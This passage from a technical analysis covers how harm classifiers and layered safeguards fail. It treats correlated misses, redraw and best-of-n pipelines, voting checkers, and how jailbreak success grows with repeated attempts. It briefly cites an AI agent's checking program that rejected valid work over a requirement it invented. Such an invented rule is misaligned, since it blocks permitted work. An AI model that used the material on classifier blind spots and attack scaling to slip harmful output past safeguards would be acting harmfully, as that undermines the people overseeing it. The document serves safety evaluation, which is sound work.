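After the team published the paper, one member spent about 40 minutes using the lab's tools to look for more blatant failures and found some. In one, a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave this a 0.10% chance of being an injury, which is below all four thresholds the team had chosen, so the filter would have accepted it. Redwood Research also tested the classifier on examples that contractors had written with the tools. Even at a threshold of 0.5, it classified more than 99% of them as harmless, although people had labelled 79% of the similar examples in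 the training set as injurious.

A person wrote both the prompt and the completion in the exploding-eyes example, and the language model might never produce anything like it. The example therefore doesn't measure how often the model proposes a harmful completion that gets past the classifier, which is what matters for a redraw system. But it does show that the classifier missed some obvious injuries, as well as borderline cases like the ones in the random test set. Its blind spots for obvious injuries weren't apparent from the pooled false-negative rate of 0.08%.

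Redrawing makes blind spots like this more dangerous. Suppose 1% of the model's completions for a fight scene fall into a blind spot, and the classifier rejects all the others because of the scene itself. A system that draws once would serve a completion with an injury 1% of the time. The story writer, with its 100 draws, would serve one 63% of the time, and making the classifier stricter on the other 99% of completions wouldn't help.

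The classifiers were small, and Redwood Research thought different training choices might have produced better results, so it didn't conclude that the approach had failed. The team suggested training on the most blatant failures rather than borderline ones, and updating the classifier more often while contractors searched for new examples.

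## Are the classifier's mistakes independent from one draw to the next?

A classifier with a false-negative rate of 1% might have a 1% chance of missing any harmful completion, whatever the prompt, or it might miss every harmful completion on one prompt in a hundred and catch all of them on the other 99. A test set with one harmful completion per prompt gives the same m for both classifiers, but they behave very differently when the system or the user draws again.

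### The same average with spread-out or clustered misses

Suppose a user submits each of 1,000 prompts 100 times, every completion is harmful, and the classifier accepts 1% of them on average, or 1,000 of 100,000. If its misses are independent and equally likely on every prompt, each prompt has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63% chance of getting at least one harmful completion through. About 634 prompts then fail, most of them only once or twice. If the misses are all concentrated on 10 prompts, only those prompts fail, on all 100 attempts.

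The same contrast appears in a redraw pipeline with no retry cap. At p = 0.99 and a = 5%, the served failure rate is 51% if misses are spread out and about 1% if they are clustered. With clustered misses, the pipeline fails 99% of the time on the affected prompts. It never fails on the rest, because the classifier rejects every harmful completion and the pipeline redraws until a harmless one is accepted, which takes about 105 draws on average.

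Among prompts with the same p, variation in m therefore lowers the share that fail, which is the opposite of the effect of variation in p. F(p) gets steeper as p rises but levels off as m rises, because a pipeline that already fails half the time has little room to get worse.

However, the failures that remain when misses are clustered are persistent. A request that succeeds once will work every time for anyone who has it, so limiting the number of attempts doesn't help. If misses were spread out, someone who repeated a successful request would probably get a refusal.

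Uneven miss rates can also cause many more failures if m is high on the prompts where p is high. Suppose a developer has 10,000 prompts, of which 9,900 have p = 0.1 and 100 have p = 0.99. Sampling one completion per prompt gives 1,089 harmful completions on average, and the classifier misses 1% of them, or about 11. The table shows how many prompts fail, depending on which prompts those misses occur on.

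| Where the classifier misses | Failures with one draw | Failures with unlimited redraws |
|---|---|---|
| Only on prompts with p = 0.1, where m = 1.1% | 11 | 13 |
| On all prompts, with m = 1% | 11 | 63 |
| On all 100 prompts with p = 0.99, where m = 11% | 11 | 92 |
| On 11 of the prompts with p = 0.99, where m = 100% | 11 | 11 |

A developer who draws once per prompt would see no difference between the four rows. With redraws, the worst case is a moderately high m on every dangerous prompt. An 11% miss rate is enough to make 92 of the 100 fail, because the pipeline redraws so many times on each one. The pooled rate stays at 1% because most of the harmful completions in the test set come from the milder prompts.

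### What a second classifier adds

Developers often add a second classifier to catch what the first one misses. If each misses 1% of harmful completions and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same completion 0.01% of the time. If they miss exactly the same completions, the joint rate is still 1%. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula:

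joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two classifiers' misses, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. When misses are rare, even a very weak correlation can account for most of the rate at which both classifiers miss. If each has a 1% miss rate, a correlation of 0.01 doubles the joint rate to 0.02%, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to 0.11%. For a redraw pipeline at p = 0.99, ignoring any extra false positives, the served failure rate would be about 1% if the misses were unrelated and 10% if ρ were 0.1.

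Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested pairs of checkers that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database. The test set had 560 actions that a checker should block. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of these. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time. When Yang paired one of these judges with a set of 174 text-matching rules, which missed 13.4% alone, both missed the same action 1.3% of the time, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

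To compare pairs, Yang calculates how many independent layers would produce the observed joint miss rate. Two judges were equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.6 layers, depending on the pair and on whether escalating an action to a human counted as a catch. The rules plus one judge were equivalent to between 1.8 and 2.1. Using judges from different companies had no clear advantage. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found similarly that different models often gave the same wrong answer on ordinary test questions. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to have more correlated errors, so replacing both judges with better ones may reduce joint misses by less than their individual miss rates suggest.

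The rules are not a general solution, though. They missed 53% of the actions in a set they weren't designed for, and the data were too limited to establish that their errors were independent of the judges'. No one in the study was trying to get around the checkers. An extra pack of rules cut the rule layer's own misses by a fifth but caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through, which is a good reason to measure the rules and judges together.

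Redwood Research's baseline and final story classifiers missed at least one of the same injuries. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of shared misses would have been about 0.002.

Two classifiers can miss the same harmful completions without sharing a flaw, because some completions are harder to recognise and any classifier will tend to miss those. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that differences in difficulty between requests explained much of the joint failure among the safeguards they tested. Yang estimated that difficulty accounted for between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on how he measured it, and concluded that the data were insufficient to determine the exact share.

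### Checking the same completion again

Running the same classifier again on the same text adds almost no information, because the score is usually the same. *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of moderation systems, ran most of its classifiers five times on the same inputs, with randomness turned off where possible. One classifier scored 87.6% on 1,400 prompts, with a spread of 0.1 percentage points between runs. If each verdict had independently had an 87.6% chance of being right, the spread would have been about one point, so nearly all the verdicts must have been the same in every run.

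A language model's verdicts on the same completion vary more when it reasons first, because it samples its reasoning. *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2024) describes a redraw pipeline built around this variation. Several copies of a checker read the same completion separately and vote. If enough of them disapprove, the system discards the completion and draws another.

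Their test case was a customer-service bot told to keep an access key secret, and a single prompt that often made it give the key away. They sampled 50 completions for this prompt and checked each one 50 times. Eleven of the completions revealed something about the key, so the base failure rate was 22%. The checkers approved 18.4% of the time when the completion was bad and 95.3% when it was good.

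The simpler of their two estimators uses the 18.4% approval rate for every bad completion. Adding voters then reduces the failure rate very quickly, to one in a trillion at 41 times the cost of generating a completion without checks. The other estimator gives each of the 50 completions its own approval rate. A bad completion that the checkers approve half the time passes the vote far more often than one they approve 5% of the time, so a few convincing completions cause most of the failures. With this estimator, reaching one in a trillion costs about 160 times as much as generating an unchecked completion.

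Watts and Sokol then ran the system with six checkers until it had approved 1,000 completions. The system rejected a completion if at least four checkers disapproved. Thirty-two of the approved completions (3.2%) were unsafe, halfway between the simple estimator's prediction of 2.2% and the other estimator's 4.2%.

The published counts support the estimator with separate approval rates more strongly than this suggests. The system generated 1,137 completions and rejected 137, one of them wrongly. The vote let through 32 bad completions, so 168 were bad in total. The base failure rate in this run was therefore about 15%, not 22%, which made the simple estimator look more accurate than it was. The vote let through 19% of the bad completions. The simple estimator implies 8%, and the one with separate approval rates implies roughly 15%.

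The one-in-a-trillion figure is an extrapolation across more than ten orders of magnitude, since 3.2% is the only failure rate the authors measured with the checkers in place. At such low rates, the failure rate depends on the bad completions that the checkers are most likely to approve, and the sample contains only 11 bad completions. Suppose one bad completion in a thousand is so plausible that the checkers approve it as often as a good one. A sample of 11 would almost certainly include none of these, but the failure rate could never fall below about one in 3,500, however many checkers voted. All 50 completions also came from the same prompt, so they don't show how approval rates vary between prompts.

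Iyengar proves the general version of this limit for majority votes. As the number of votes grows, the share of wrong answers that pass approaches the share that individual checks approve more than half the time, plus half of the share they approve exactly half the time. That share was large in a set of competition mathematics problems, where a third of the 11,015 wrong answers got past at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote of nine checks accepted 53.4% of the wrong answers, compared with 50.7% for a single check. It also accepted more of the correct answers, and the system's overall success barely changed. On harder science questions, the nine-check vote cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, because fewer of those answers got past most of the judges. Voting removes the random part of a checker's errors, so its value depends on how much of the error is random.

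### Do harm classifiers miss more on some prompts than on others?

No published study appears to have sampled many harmful completions per prompt and reported a harm classifier's miss rate for each prompt. The available evidence either comes from other kinds of checkers or breaks down misses by topic or style.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *VerifierBench* that mistakes cluster by task. They had AI agents write a separate checking program for each of 222 tasks and ran the programs on 4,993 valid and invalid solutions. In one batch, written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the programs wrongly rejected 37% of valid solutions overall. The program accepted every valid solution on 123 tasks, none on 76, and some on only 23. In records for nine models, programs that rejected everything, valid or not, produced 88–96% of all false rejections. Often the cause was a requirement that the agent had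 invented. One program rejected all nine valid solutions because they used a harmless query missing from its list of permitted tools.

These are false rejections, so a redraw pipeline with such a checker would run out of draws rather than serve harmful output. Each task also had its own program, which makes errors more likely to cluster than they would be with one classifier for all prompts. The closest evidence on false acceptances comes from programming, where Stroebl and colleagues found that the wrong programs that passed their tests came largely from a subset of tasks with poor tests.

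Work on harm classifiers also gives some reason to expect errors to cluster by prompt. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), a language model graded responses for several kinds of harm and missed 76 of the 146 cases that people had labelled harmful. Of the missed cases, 63 had an educational or explanatory framing. A prompt that asks for an explanation will tend to get one on every draw, so a grader with this weakness would probably miss many of the harmful completions for that prompt.

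Slight evidence also suggests that m can be high where p is high. *MultiTurnPSB* (2026), a medical safety study, tested a classifier that missed 5.4% of harmful prompts overall but 27.5% of those involving misinformation, the category where the language models were also most likely to fail. This comparison is between categories, and the classifier read prompts instead of completions, so it doesn't show that m and p rise together from prompt to prompt.

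Training can create this kind of blind spot. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce false positives in its completion classifier by relabelling 19,033 borderline responses as safe. The false-positive rate halved, but the share of harmful responses that the classifier caught fell by 17 percentage points. The paper interprets this as a sign that the classifier had begun to treat the entire topic as safe. The revised training set pairs each safe example with an unsafe response to the same prompt, similar in length and vocabulary, so that the topic alone no longer predicts the label.

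*FLAME* (2025) reports that, if errors are independent, a chat moderation system with a 1% false-positive rate per message should raise at least one false alarm in 4.9% of five-message conversations. In production, the share of conversations with a false alarm was about 1.8 times the per-message rate. The developers attribute this to most people using the system safely. But false alarms that cluster in a few conversations would also lower the ratio, and this ratio alone isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

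### Measuring m for each prompt

A developer can detect clustering with just two harmful completions per prompt. If the classifier's mistakes are independent once the prompt is fixed, then

share of prompts where it misses both = (average m)² + variance of m across prompts

With an average m of 1%, the classifier misses both completions on 0.01% of prompts if every prompt has the same m, and on 1% if the misses are fully clustered. The formula is the same as for two stacked classifiers, with completions in place of classifiers.

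Finding out which prompts are affected takes more completions. With 100 harmful completions from each prompt, a prompt with m = 50% is obvious, but a prompt with m = 1% still has a 37% chance of showing no misses. The developer also needs enough prompts, because extra completions from the same few can't make up for testing too few. If the classifier fails badly on one prompt in a hundred, the developer needs about 300 prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

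The test takes the least work for the prompts that matter most. When p is close to 1, nearly every draw is harmful, so the developer can sample 1,000 completions, run the classifier on all of them, and ask people to read only the ones it accepted and a small sample of the rest. For a prompt with p = 0.001, the same 1,000 draws would yield about one harmful completion. But a high m matters much less for such a prompt, because the pipeline will usually find a harmless completion right away.

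An automatic judge is risky here because it may miss the same completions as the classifier and hide the clustering. The evaluators in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) labeled 16.4% of hazardous responses as safe, and unusual formats were harder for both automatic judges and trained people to assess.

The results should list p and m together for each prompt, with the number of harmful completions used to estimate each m. A developer can then compute F(p) with each prompt's own rates and average across prompts, which accounts for any tendency of m to rise with p. If there are too few harmful completions to estimate m for each prompt, the miss rate among prompts with p above 0.9 is still much more informative for a redraw pipeline than the pooled rate.

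## How does the risk grow with the number of attempts?

A user who keeps sending the same harmful request needs only one harmful completion to get through. The *per-attempt success rate*, θ, is the chance that a single attempt gets one through. "Success" here means the user's success, which is a failure for the system.

If the pipeline draws one completion per attempt and the classifier misses the same share of harmful completions on every prompt, θ is simply pm. For example, p = 0.1 and m = 1% give θ = 0.1%. If the attempts are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − θ)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

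1 − (1 − θ)^N

If each attempt has a θ = 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 9.5% for 100 attempts and 63% for 1,000. The risk grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts at first and levels off once a success is likely. For any small θ, 1/θ attempts give about a 63% chance of at least one success, and 3/θ attempts give about 95%.

The formula doesn't include the false-positive rate, a, because a user who wants harmful output gains nothing from a harmless completion, whether or not the classifier accepts it. If a stricter threshold halves m, it also halves θ, no matter how many more harmless completions it rejects, and the user needs about twice as many attempts.

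Some pipelines redraw after a rejection and also let the user ask again. For these, θ is F(p), the failure rate with unlimited redraws, instead of pm. This makes little difference at p = 0.1, where θ is 0.12% instead of 0.1%, but at p = 0.99, θ is 51% instead of 1%.

### How little a single attempt reveals

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of simply repeating a request. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small, older open model, and sampled 100 answers to each without changing the wording. They used the default sampling settings of a common tool for running such models, so the set-up was not designed to provoke harmful answers.

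When the model answered each request once, the strictest judge counted no successes. With 100 answers per request, it counted at least one success for half of the requests. In an informal check, one of the researchers read the answers and put the figure at roughly 42%. With a much looser judge, which counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, the figure was 100%, partly because the model sometimes produced incoherent text.

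A score of 0 out of 50 is compatible with a high risk under repeated attempts. If every request had θ = 0.69%, half of them would succeed within 100 attempts, yet there would be a 71% chance that none of the 50 succeeded on the first attempt. With this score, a developer who tested each request only once can't tell this model from one that always refuses.

### Requests with different success rates

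*ASR@N*, the attack success rate at N, is the share of harmful requests that succeed at least once in N attempts. If every request had the same θ, ASR@N would follow the formula for a single request, and the share of requests without a success would fall exponentially, by a factor of about 2.7 every 100 attempts at θ = 1%.

When θ varies between requests, the share of requests that still have no success falls much more slowly. Suppose half of the requests have θ = 10%, a quarter have θ = 1%, an eighth have θ = 0.1%, and so on. The table gives this share as a percentage.

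| Attempts | From the θ = 10% group | From the θ = 1% group | From the θ = 0.1% group | From all other groups | Total without a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.4% | 22.6% | 12.4% | 12.5% | 64.9% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 9.2% | 11.3% | 12.4% | 32.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 16.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.2% | 8.2% |

The total share of requests without a success halves with every tenfold increase in attempts, although no single request behaves this way. Within each group, the share falls exponentially to nearly zero, and each successive group takes ten times as many attempts to get there. Added together, the groups give a *power law*, in which the share without a success is proportional to the number of attempts, N, raised to a negative power (here −0.3).

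In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) used this argument to explain how a power law can appear even if each problem's failure rate falls exponentially. In 2024, Brown and colleagues had found a power law when language models made repeated attempts at mathematics problems, and Hughes and colleagues had found one for repeated attacks on models. Both groups plotted the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is nearly equal to the share of requests without a success once most requests have succeeded.

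Schaeffer and colleagues reanalyzed both datasets, which covered 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests, and confirmed that the curve for each problem or request was exponential, even where the average followed a power law. They also proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of θ near zero is proportional to θ^(b−1). At large N, the growth of ASR@N therefore depends almost entirely on how many requests have a very small θ. Whether an easy request has θ = 25% or 75% hardly matters, because it succeeds within the first few attempts either way.

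For one model in the data, Llama 3 8B, the share of requests without a success fell faster than a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that every request succeeded within the sampling budget, so no group of very resistant requests slowed the average decline.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, cover both patterns with one formula. For large N, the share without a success is roughly

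C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

If some requests have a θ arbitrarily close to zero, the constant μ is zero and the curve follows a power law. If every request's θ is above some positive minimum, μ is positive and the exponential factor eventually dominates. In the paper's experiments on open models, strong attacks moved the curve from a power law towards an exponential.

A real test set has a finite number of requests, so a power law can only describe the middle of its curve. If even the most resistant request has a θ above zero, the curve eventually becomes exponential. If some requests have a θ of zero, because the model refuses them every time, ASR@N levels off below 100%.

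### A formula for the whole set of requests

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for ASR@N by assuming that θ follows a Beta distribution across requests. Beta distributions are a flexible family on the interval from 0 to 1, with two positive parameters, α and β. The density is proportional to θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1), and the mean is α/(α + β). When α is below 1, the density rises without limit as θ approaches zero, so the set contains many very resistant requests.

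The share of requests without a success after N attempts is the average of (1 − θ)^N over this distribution. Multiplying the density by (1 − θ)^N has the same effect as replacing β with β + N, so the average is a ratio of two normalising constants:

1 − ASR@N = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β) = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)]

B is the beta function, which makes the density integrate to 1, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large N, the last ratio is close to N^(−α), so

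1 − ASR@N ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

Under this model, if the first j attempts on a request have all failed, the next one succeeds with probability α/(α + β + j). This probability keeps falling because each failure is evidence that the request is resistant, and after many failures it is close to α/j. Multiplying the failure probabilities for N attempts in a row gives the power law, in which the chance that all N fail shrinks like N^(−α). Repeated attempts leave the most resistant requests still waiting for a success, much as repeated draws in the redraw pipeline leave the most dangerous prompts still waiting.

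Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in their simulations. These values are illustrative, but they fall in the range the team later found in real data. The mean θ is 9.1%, but about 30% of requests have a θ below 1% and about 12% have one below 0.1%. The table compares ASR@N for these requests with ASR@N for a set in which every request has θ = 9.1%.

| Attempts N | ASR@N with θ from Beta(0.4, 4) | ASR@N if every request had θ = 9.1% |
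|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89% | nearly 100% |
| 10,000 | 96% | nearly 100% |

The two sets are indistinguishable in a test with one attempt per request. After 100 attempts on each request, no attempt has succeeded for about a quarter of the requests in the first set, compared with fewer than one in 10,000 in the second. Another attempt on one of the remaining requests in the first set has about a 0.4% chance of success.

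The curve 1 − (1 − θ)^N gets flatter as θ rises, because each request counts as at most one success, however many of its attempts succeed. Using the average θ for every request therefore overstates the share of requests that succeed. Using the average p, however, understates the failure rate under redrawing.

Feng and colleagues show that if an attacker picks a new harmful request at random for every attempt, the chance of at least one success depends only on the mean θ. In the example, this chance is 61% after 10 attempts, compared with 41% for an attacker who keeps trying the same randomly chosen request. By switching requests, an attacker can avoid getting stuck on a resistant one, but this only helps someone who would accept any harmful completion rather than one particular set of instructions.

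### Forecasting 1,000 attempts from 100

Measuring ASR@1,000 directly takes 1,000 attempts per request, and a judge must evaluate each completion. Developers would therefore like to forecast it from fewer attempts.

They don't need a forecast for values of N up to the number of attempts they have made. If a request succeeded s times in n attempts, an unbiased estimate of its chance of success within N attempts is

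1 − C(n − s, N) / C(n, N)

Here C(n, N) is the number of ways to choose N attempts from n, so the estimate is the share of those selections that include at least one success. For example, with 2 successes in 100 attempts, the chance of success within 10 attempts is about 19%. Averaging over requests gives the curve from ASR@1 to ASR@100. But the formula is undefined when N is greater than n, as Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*.

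Feng and colleagues' baseline for extrapolating to more attempts is to estimate each request's θ as s/n and put this into 1 − (1 − θ)^N. They find that the result is usually much too low. If a request has no successes in 100 attempts, the estimated θ is zero, so the estimated risk is zero however large N is. But a request with θ = 0.1% has a 90% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts and a 63% chance of producing at least one in 1,000.

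A request with at least one success in 100 attempts has an estimated θ of at least 1%, so the method predicts near-certain success within 1,000 attempts. The forecast of ASR@1,000 is therefore almost the same as the measured ASR@100. In the Beta(0.4, 4) example, the forecast would be about 74%, but the true ASR@1,000 is 89%.

The method that Feng and colleagues propose, called SABER, uses the pattern of successes across all requests to estimate how many of the unsuccessful ones are merely resistant. With 159 requests from Beta(0.4, 4) and 100 attempts at each, about 42 requests would have no successes, 16 would have one and 11 would have two. SABER finds the α and β that make the observed counts most likely. It then extends the measured curve from n attempts to N:

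1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

In the example, 26.4% of requests have no success after 100 attempts. The forecast multiplies this share by 0.1^0.4, or 0.398, which leaves 10.5% without a success after 1,000 attempts. The forecast share with at least one success is therefore 89.5%, close to the exact value of 89.4%.

Real requests may not follow a Beta distribution, so Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set. They used all 12 combinations of three automated attack methods, two language models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. For each combination they made 10,000 attempts per request, enough to measure ASR@1,000 accurately. They then made the forecast using only 100 of those attempts per request, drawn at random, and repeated this five times.

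On average, the SABER forecast was off from the measured value by 1.66 percentage points, and the naive forecast by 12.04. The table gives the six results for one of the two judges. The other judge counted fewer successes in every case.

| Attack and model | Measured ASR@1,000 | Naive forecast | SABER forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A, GPT-4.1-mini | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| Attack A, Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
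| Attack B, GPT-4.1-mini | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Attack B, Llama-3.1-8B | 97.6% | 81.1% | 96.4% |
| Attack C, GPT-4.1-mini | 100.0% | 97.5% | 99.7% |
| Attack C, Llama-3.1-8B | 98.7% | 86.5% | 96.4% |

The naive forecast was too low in 11 of the 12 combinations and correct in the twelfth, where every request succeeded. SABER was too low in 9 combinations and too high in 2, and its largest error was 6 points. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this bias but haven't explained it. The errors are small, but in a safety forecast it is worse to underestimate the risk than to overestimate it.

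The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in 9 of the 12 combinations. In the other three, too many requests succeeded almost never or almost always. The forecasts for these three were still within about 6 points, probably because SABER starts from the measured ASR@100 and uses the fitted distribution only for the remaining requests.

Kazdan and colleagues had already proposed fitting a Beta distribution to the counts in this way, and tested it on programming and mathematics problems as well as harmful requests. Their method predicted success rates at large N better than the alternatives they tried. Fitting a straight line to the early part of the curve on logarithmic axes did badly, and sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. Schaeffer and colleagues' earlier fitting method consistently underestimated success rates at large N. Kazdan and colleagues also recommend giving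 more attempts to the requests with the fewest successes, since those requests determine the rest of the curve.

### Why the ranking of attacks can change

An attack with a higher success rate on the first attempt can have a lower one after more attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Attack A started ahead of Attack B, but B had overtaken it by 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, B had succeeded on 93% of requests and A on 75%.

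The fitted distributions explain the change. For Attack A, α was 0.16 and β was 0.44. The mean θ was 27%, but requests were concentrated at the two extremes, so the attack worked quickly on some and almost never on others. For Attack B, α was 0.37 and β was 2.14. The mean θ was only 15%, but fewer requests were nearly impossible, so further attempts raised the success rate more. A developer who ranked the attacks by single-attempt success would have put A first, even though B was the greater risk from anyone able to automate their requests.

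In one passage, Feng and colleagues write that a small α makes the risk rise quickly, but under their formula a small α makes it rise slowly. Making ten times as many attempts cuts the number of requests still without a success by 31% when α = 0.16 and by 57% when α = 0.37.

Nguyen and colleagues also found, on another small model, that the ranking of two attacks reversed when they changed the number of answers each was allowed. One attack led by 32 points before the change and trailed by 50 after it. They also cut the number of separate searches that one of the attacks could run, so the number of attempts may not account for the whole change.

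SABER can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given ASR. For three combinations, Feng and colleagues used 200 attempts per request to predict how many it would take to succeed on 95% of requests. The predictions were 466, 382 and 197, and the measured numbers were 484, 320 and 223. None of the measured numbers was far above the 200 attempts already made, especially the third. Longer forecasts are less reliable because the required number depends on 1/α. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, it takes about 1,200 attempts to reach 90%, 6,600 to reach 95%, and 370,000 to reach 99%.

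### Adding a classifier to the pipeline

Feng and colleagues attacked the language models without a separate classifier in place, and used the judges only to score the answers. Halder and colleagues also say they didn't examine additional defences. These results therefore describe how often a model produces harmful completions under attack, without the added protection of a filter.

If a classifier missed a constant 1% of harmful completions, it would multiply every θ by 0.01. At large N, an attacker would need about 100 times as many attempts to reach the same ASR. For the Beta(0.4, 4) requests, ASR@100 would fall from 74% to 8%, and ASR@1,000 from 89% to 40%. ASR@10,000 would be 74%, the same as ASR@100 without the classifier. The exponent α would stay the same, because multiplying every θ by a constant doesn't change the shape of the distribution near zero. The classifier would make attacks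 slower and more expensive, which can be valuable, but it wouldn't cap ASR@N.

If a classifier's misses cluster on a few requests, only those requests could eventually succeed, however many attempts are made, because the classifier would block the rest every time. An attack test can measure how much misses cluster only if it includes an output classifier.

The formulas also assume that attempts on the same request are independent and have the same θ each time. Kazdan and colleagues point out that this rules out attackers who learn from earlier refusals. Such attackers may raise θ from one attempt to the next, which would make the forecast too low. The forecast can also be too high when attempts are nearly identical, because they may all fail for the same reason. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations go wrong, therefore recommends that evaluators choose the numbers of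 attempts in advance and report success at each, along with how varied the attempts were. It also warns that the resulting curve depends on the particular attack and judge as much as on the model.

The accuracy of SABER may not carry over to newer systems either. Feng and colleagues tested only one set of requests, and both of their models were small and well behind the frontier when the study appeared. They left out the most expensive models because of cost, and they note that their attacks weren't necessarily the strongest available. A newer model may refuse some of these requests every time. The Beta model gives no probability to a θ of exactly zero, so it would predict that such requests eventually succeed. Feng and colleagues describe an extension that adds a group of impossible requests, but it is hard to tell from 100 failures in a row whether θ is zero or one in 10,000.

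## Does keeping the completion with the lowest harm score avoid the problem?

*Best-of-n* selection serves the lowest-scoring of n completions. A larger n makes at least one harmless completion more likely, but it can also make the system fail more often.

With a threshold, a harmful completion that scores near zero has no advantage over a harmless one that barely passes. Best-of-n selects the completion with the lowest score, so the system serves a harmful completion if the classifier scores it below all the harmless ones, no matter how many harmless ones were drawn.

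### A safe completion or a blind spot

Suppose a prompt has p = 0.9 and 1% of its harmful completions fall into a blind spot, where they score below every harmless completion. The other 99% score above every harmless one. Each draw then has a 10% chance of being harmless, a 0.9% chance of being harmful and in the blind spot, and an 89.1% chance of being harmful and outside it.

The system serves a harmless completion only if it draws at least one and nothing from the blind spot. The chance of drawing nothing from the blind spot is 0.991^n, but this includes a 0.891^n chance of drawing no harmless completion either. The failure rate is therefore

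1 − (0.991^n − 0.891^n)

| Completions drawn, n | Only recognisable harm drawn | At least one draw from the blind spot | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.1% | 0.9% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 31.5% | 8.6% | 40.2% |
| 24 | 6.3% | 19.5% | 25.8% |
| 50 | 0.3% | 36.4% | 36.7% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| 500 | 0.0% | 98.9% | 98.9% |

At first, extra draws mainly help the system find a harmless completion. After about 24 draws it has probably found one, and further draws mainly raise the chance of drawing a harmful completion in the classifier's blind spot.

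A redraw pipeline would do better than best-of-n on this prompt because it stops at the first completion it accepts, while best-of-n keeps drawing after it has found a harmless one. With a threshold just above the harmless scores, the redraw pipeline would accept 10.9% of completions, and 8.3% of those (0.9/10.9) would be harmful.

The best n also depends on the prompt. If p is 1% and the blind spot again contains 1% of the harmful completions, the failure rate is lowest at n = 2, at 0.03%. By n = 100 it returns to about 1%, the same as with no classifier. A developer who chooses a large n to handle dangerous prompts can therefore lose most of the classifier's benefit on ordinary ones.

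### When the blind spot doesn't score lowest

The rise at large n depends on blind-spot completions scoring below every harmless one. If their scores instead have the same distribution as the harmless ones, then once the system has drawn a few candidates of either kind, it is equally likely to keep any of them. The failure rate then levels off at 8.3%, as in the redraw pipeline.

If half of the harmless completions score below everything in the blind spot, a large enough sample will almost certainly include one from that half, and the lowest-scoring candidate will then be harmless. The failure rate falls to 11.5% at n = 25 and 0.4% at n = 100, and it continues towards zero as n grows.

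With the threshold just above the harmless scores, the classifier has m = 1% and a = 0 in all three cases. But with unlimited draws, best-of-n always fails in one case, fails 8.3% of the time in another, and never fails in the remaining one. The outcome depends on which completions get the lowest scores, and error rates at a threshold don't measure that.

Blind spots matter less when n is small. In the example, they add at most 0.9 percentage points per draw to the failure rate. Iyengar proves a similar bound for systems that choose at random among the answers a verifier accepts. With few draws, these systems perform almost as well as they would if the verifier never accepted a wrong answer.

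### How reward models behave as n grows

Most research on best-of-n is about reward models, which score completions for quality. A reward model learns from pairs of completions in which a person has marked the better one. The system serves the completion with the highest score.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as n grows. Because human ratings would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of completions, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of the labels, selected completions by proxy score and then checked their gold scores.

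As n grew, the gold score first rose and later fell, even though the proxy score kept improving. The gain in gold score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd), where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the system's output from what the language model normally produces (the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence). α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors undo it. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

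The decline is much slower than in the blind-spot example because d grows very slowly with n, from 2.4 at n = 1,000 to 3.2 at n = 60,000. If the gain peaked at n = 100, it would not disappear until about 5 million draws.

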